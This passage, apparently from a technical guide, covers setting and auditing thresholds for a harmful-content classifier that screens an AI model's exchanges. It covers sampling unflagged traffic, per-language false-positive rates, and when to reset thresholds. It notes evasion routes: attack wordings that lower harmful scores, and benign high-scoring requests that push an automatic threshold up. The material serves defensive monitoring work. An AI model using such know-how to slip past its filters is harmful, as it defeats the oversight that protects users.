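| 2 to 3.09 | 21,700 | 38 | 580 |
| 1 to 2 | 135,900 | 14 | 10,000 |
| Below 1 | 841,300 | 2 | 370,000 |

Finding 20 harmful exchanges in the top row takes about 130 hours. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator weights each labelled exchange by the number of exchanges in its row that it represents. If reviewers label one in ten exchanges from the top row, each harmful one they find counts as ten.

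The bottom row still needs some sampling, because a new kind of attack could score very low. But a small sample will reveal only a large failure. If reviewers label 3,000 exchanges that score below 1 and find nothing harmful, that range could still contain up to about 840 harmful exchanges a day, at 95% confidence.

A second classifier can do most of the searching for missed harmful exchanges. Suppose it clears 10% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of benign ones, like the fallible check used for the middle band. Running it on a day's unflagged traffic would leave about 10,000 exchanges for people to read, including 48 of the 54 harmful ones, and reading them would take about 110 hours. If the computing for each check counts as 0.01 false refusals, checking the whole day's traffic would count as 10,000 false refusals, so this makes sense as an occasional audit. The audit would not find attacks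 that both classifiers miss.

As with labelling near the threshold, everything reviewers mark as harmful needs a second check. The review also intrudes on privacy, since reviewers read conversations that showed no sign of a problem.

### Separate rates by language and use

An average error rate depends on the mix of tasks it was measured on. At a threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail flagged 36% of one model's harmless replies in Xiao's main experiment. The replies were split equally among four tasks, and the rate was 0% for ordinary acknowledgements, 4% for paraphrases, 65% for reused templates and 77% for quotations. If nine in ten replies had been acknowledgements and the other three tasks had shared the rest equally, the average would have been about 5%. Somebody who uses the assistant mainly to quote emails would still have found it unusable, because the rate for quotations would have been the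 same.

Measuring error rates separately for each language, type of use and input length would expose such problems, but it would take many examples. Ten languages and ten types of use alone make 100 groups, and a 0.1% cap requires 2,995 benign examples for each group, or about 300,000 in total. Even then, about five of the groups could exceed the cap by chance, since each limit holds with only 95% confidence. For 95% confidence that all 100 limits hold, each group needs about 7,600 examples.

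The larger groups supply plenty of benign examples but few harmful ones. A language with 1% of the traffic in the running example has one harmful exchange a day, so the operator would have to rely on attacks written for testing. A few of these can improve a threshold, as Aziz and colleagues showed, but aren't enough to measure how well it works. If a filter catches all 32 harmful examples in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 9%.

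Whether related groups can share examples depends on the model. When Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier with examples from one rare language and tested it on another, Gemma's average F1 was almost the same as on the original language (0.908 compared with 0.912), but Llama's F1 fell from 0.804 to 0.628. An operator with limited money should probably start with the groups whose scores differ most from the rest, and can identify them using only unlabelled traffic.

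### When to reset the threshold

A new prompt or model is an obvious reason to measure the error rates again, but traffic can also change without warning, so the operator needs a rule for detecting when it has. The number of flags per day takes no extra work to monitor. In the running example, it would vary by about 32 from day to day by chance alone, so a difference of more than 100 from the usual 1,050 deserves investigation. Real traffic varies more than chance alone would predict, and the operator can use the silent run to measure how much more.

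An operator can't tell how to adjust the threshold from a change in the number of flags alone. If benign scores rose by 0.1, the filter would flag about 1,440 exchanges a day. If attacks became ten times as common, it would flag about 1,460. The operator would have to raise the threshold in the first case to stay under a cap on false positives, but lower it in the second to follow the cost rule. Labelling 100 flags is enough to tell the cases apart, because about 3 would be harmful in the first and 32 in the second. A system that automatically raised the threshold whenever flags increased would become more lenient during an attack. Attackers could also make it raise the threshold by sending harmless requests that score high.

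An operator can hardly detect new misses from the number of flags. If attackers found a wording that lowered all harmful scores by 1, the filter would catch 14 harmful exchanges a day instead of 46. The daily total of flags would fall by 32, which is within its normal variation. Only the labelled samples of unflagged traffic, or reports from outside, would reveal the change. Rerunning a fixed set of known attacks after every update detects changes in the classifier but not changes in attackers' methods.

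Resetting the threshold too often raises the chance that at least one reset breaks the error cap. Each reset uses a new sample, and with the order-statistic method at 95% confidence, each new threshold has up to a 5% chance of giving an error rate above the cap. Over 12 monthly resets, the chance that this happens at least once could be as high as 46%. It is better to keep the current threshold until labelled data show that an error rate has moved by more than the sampling error, and then to choose the new threshold on one sample and check it on another.
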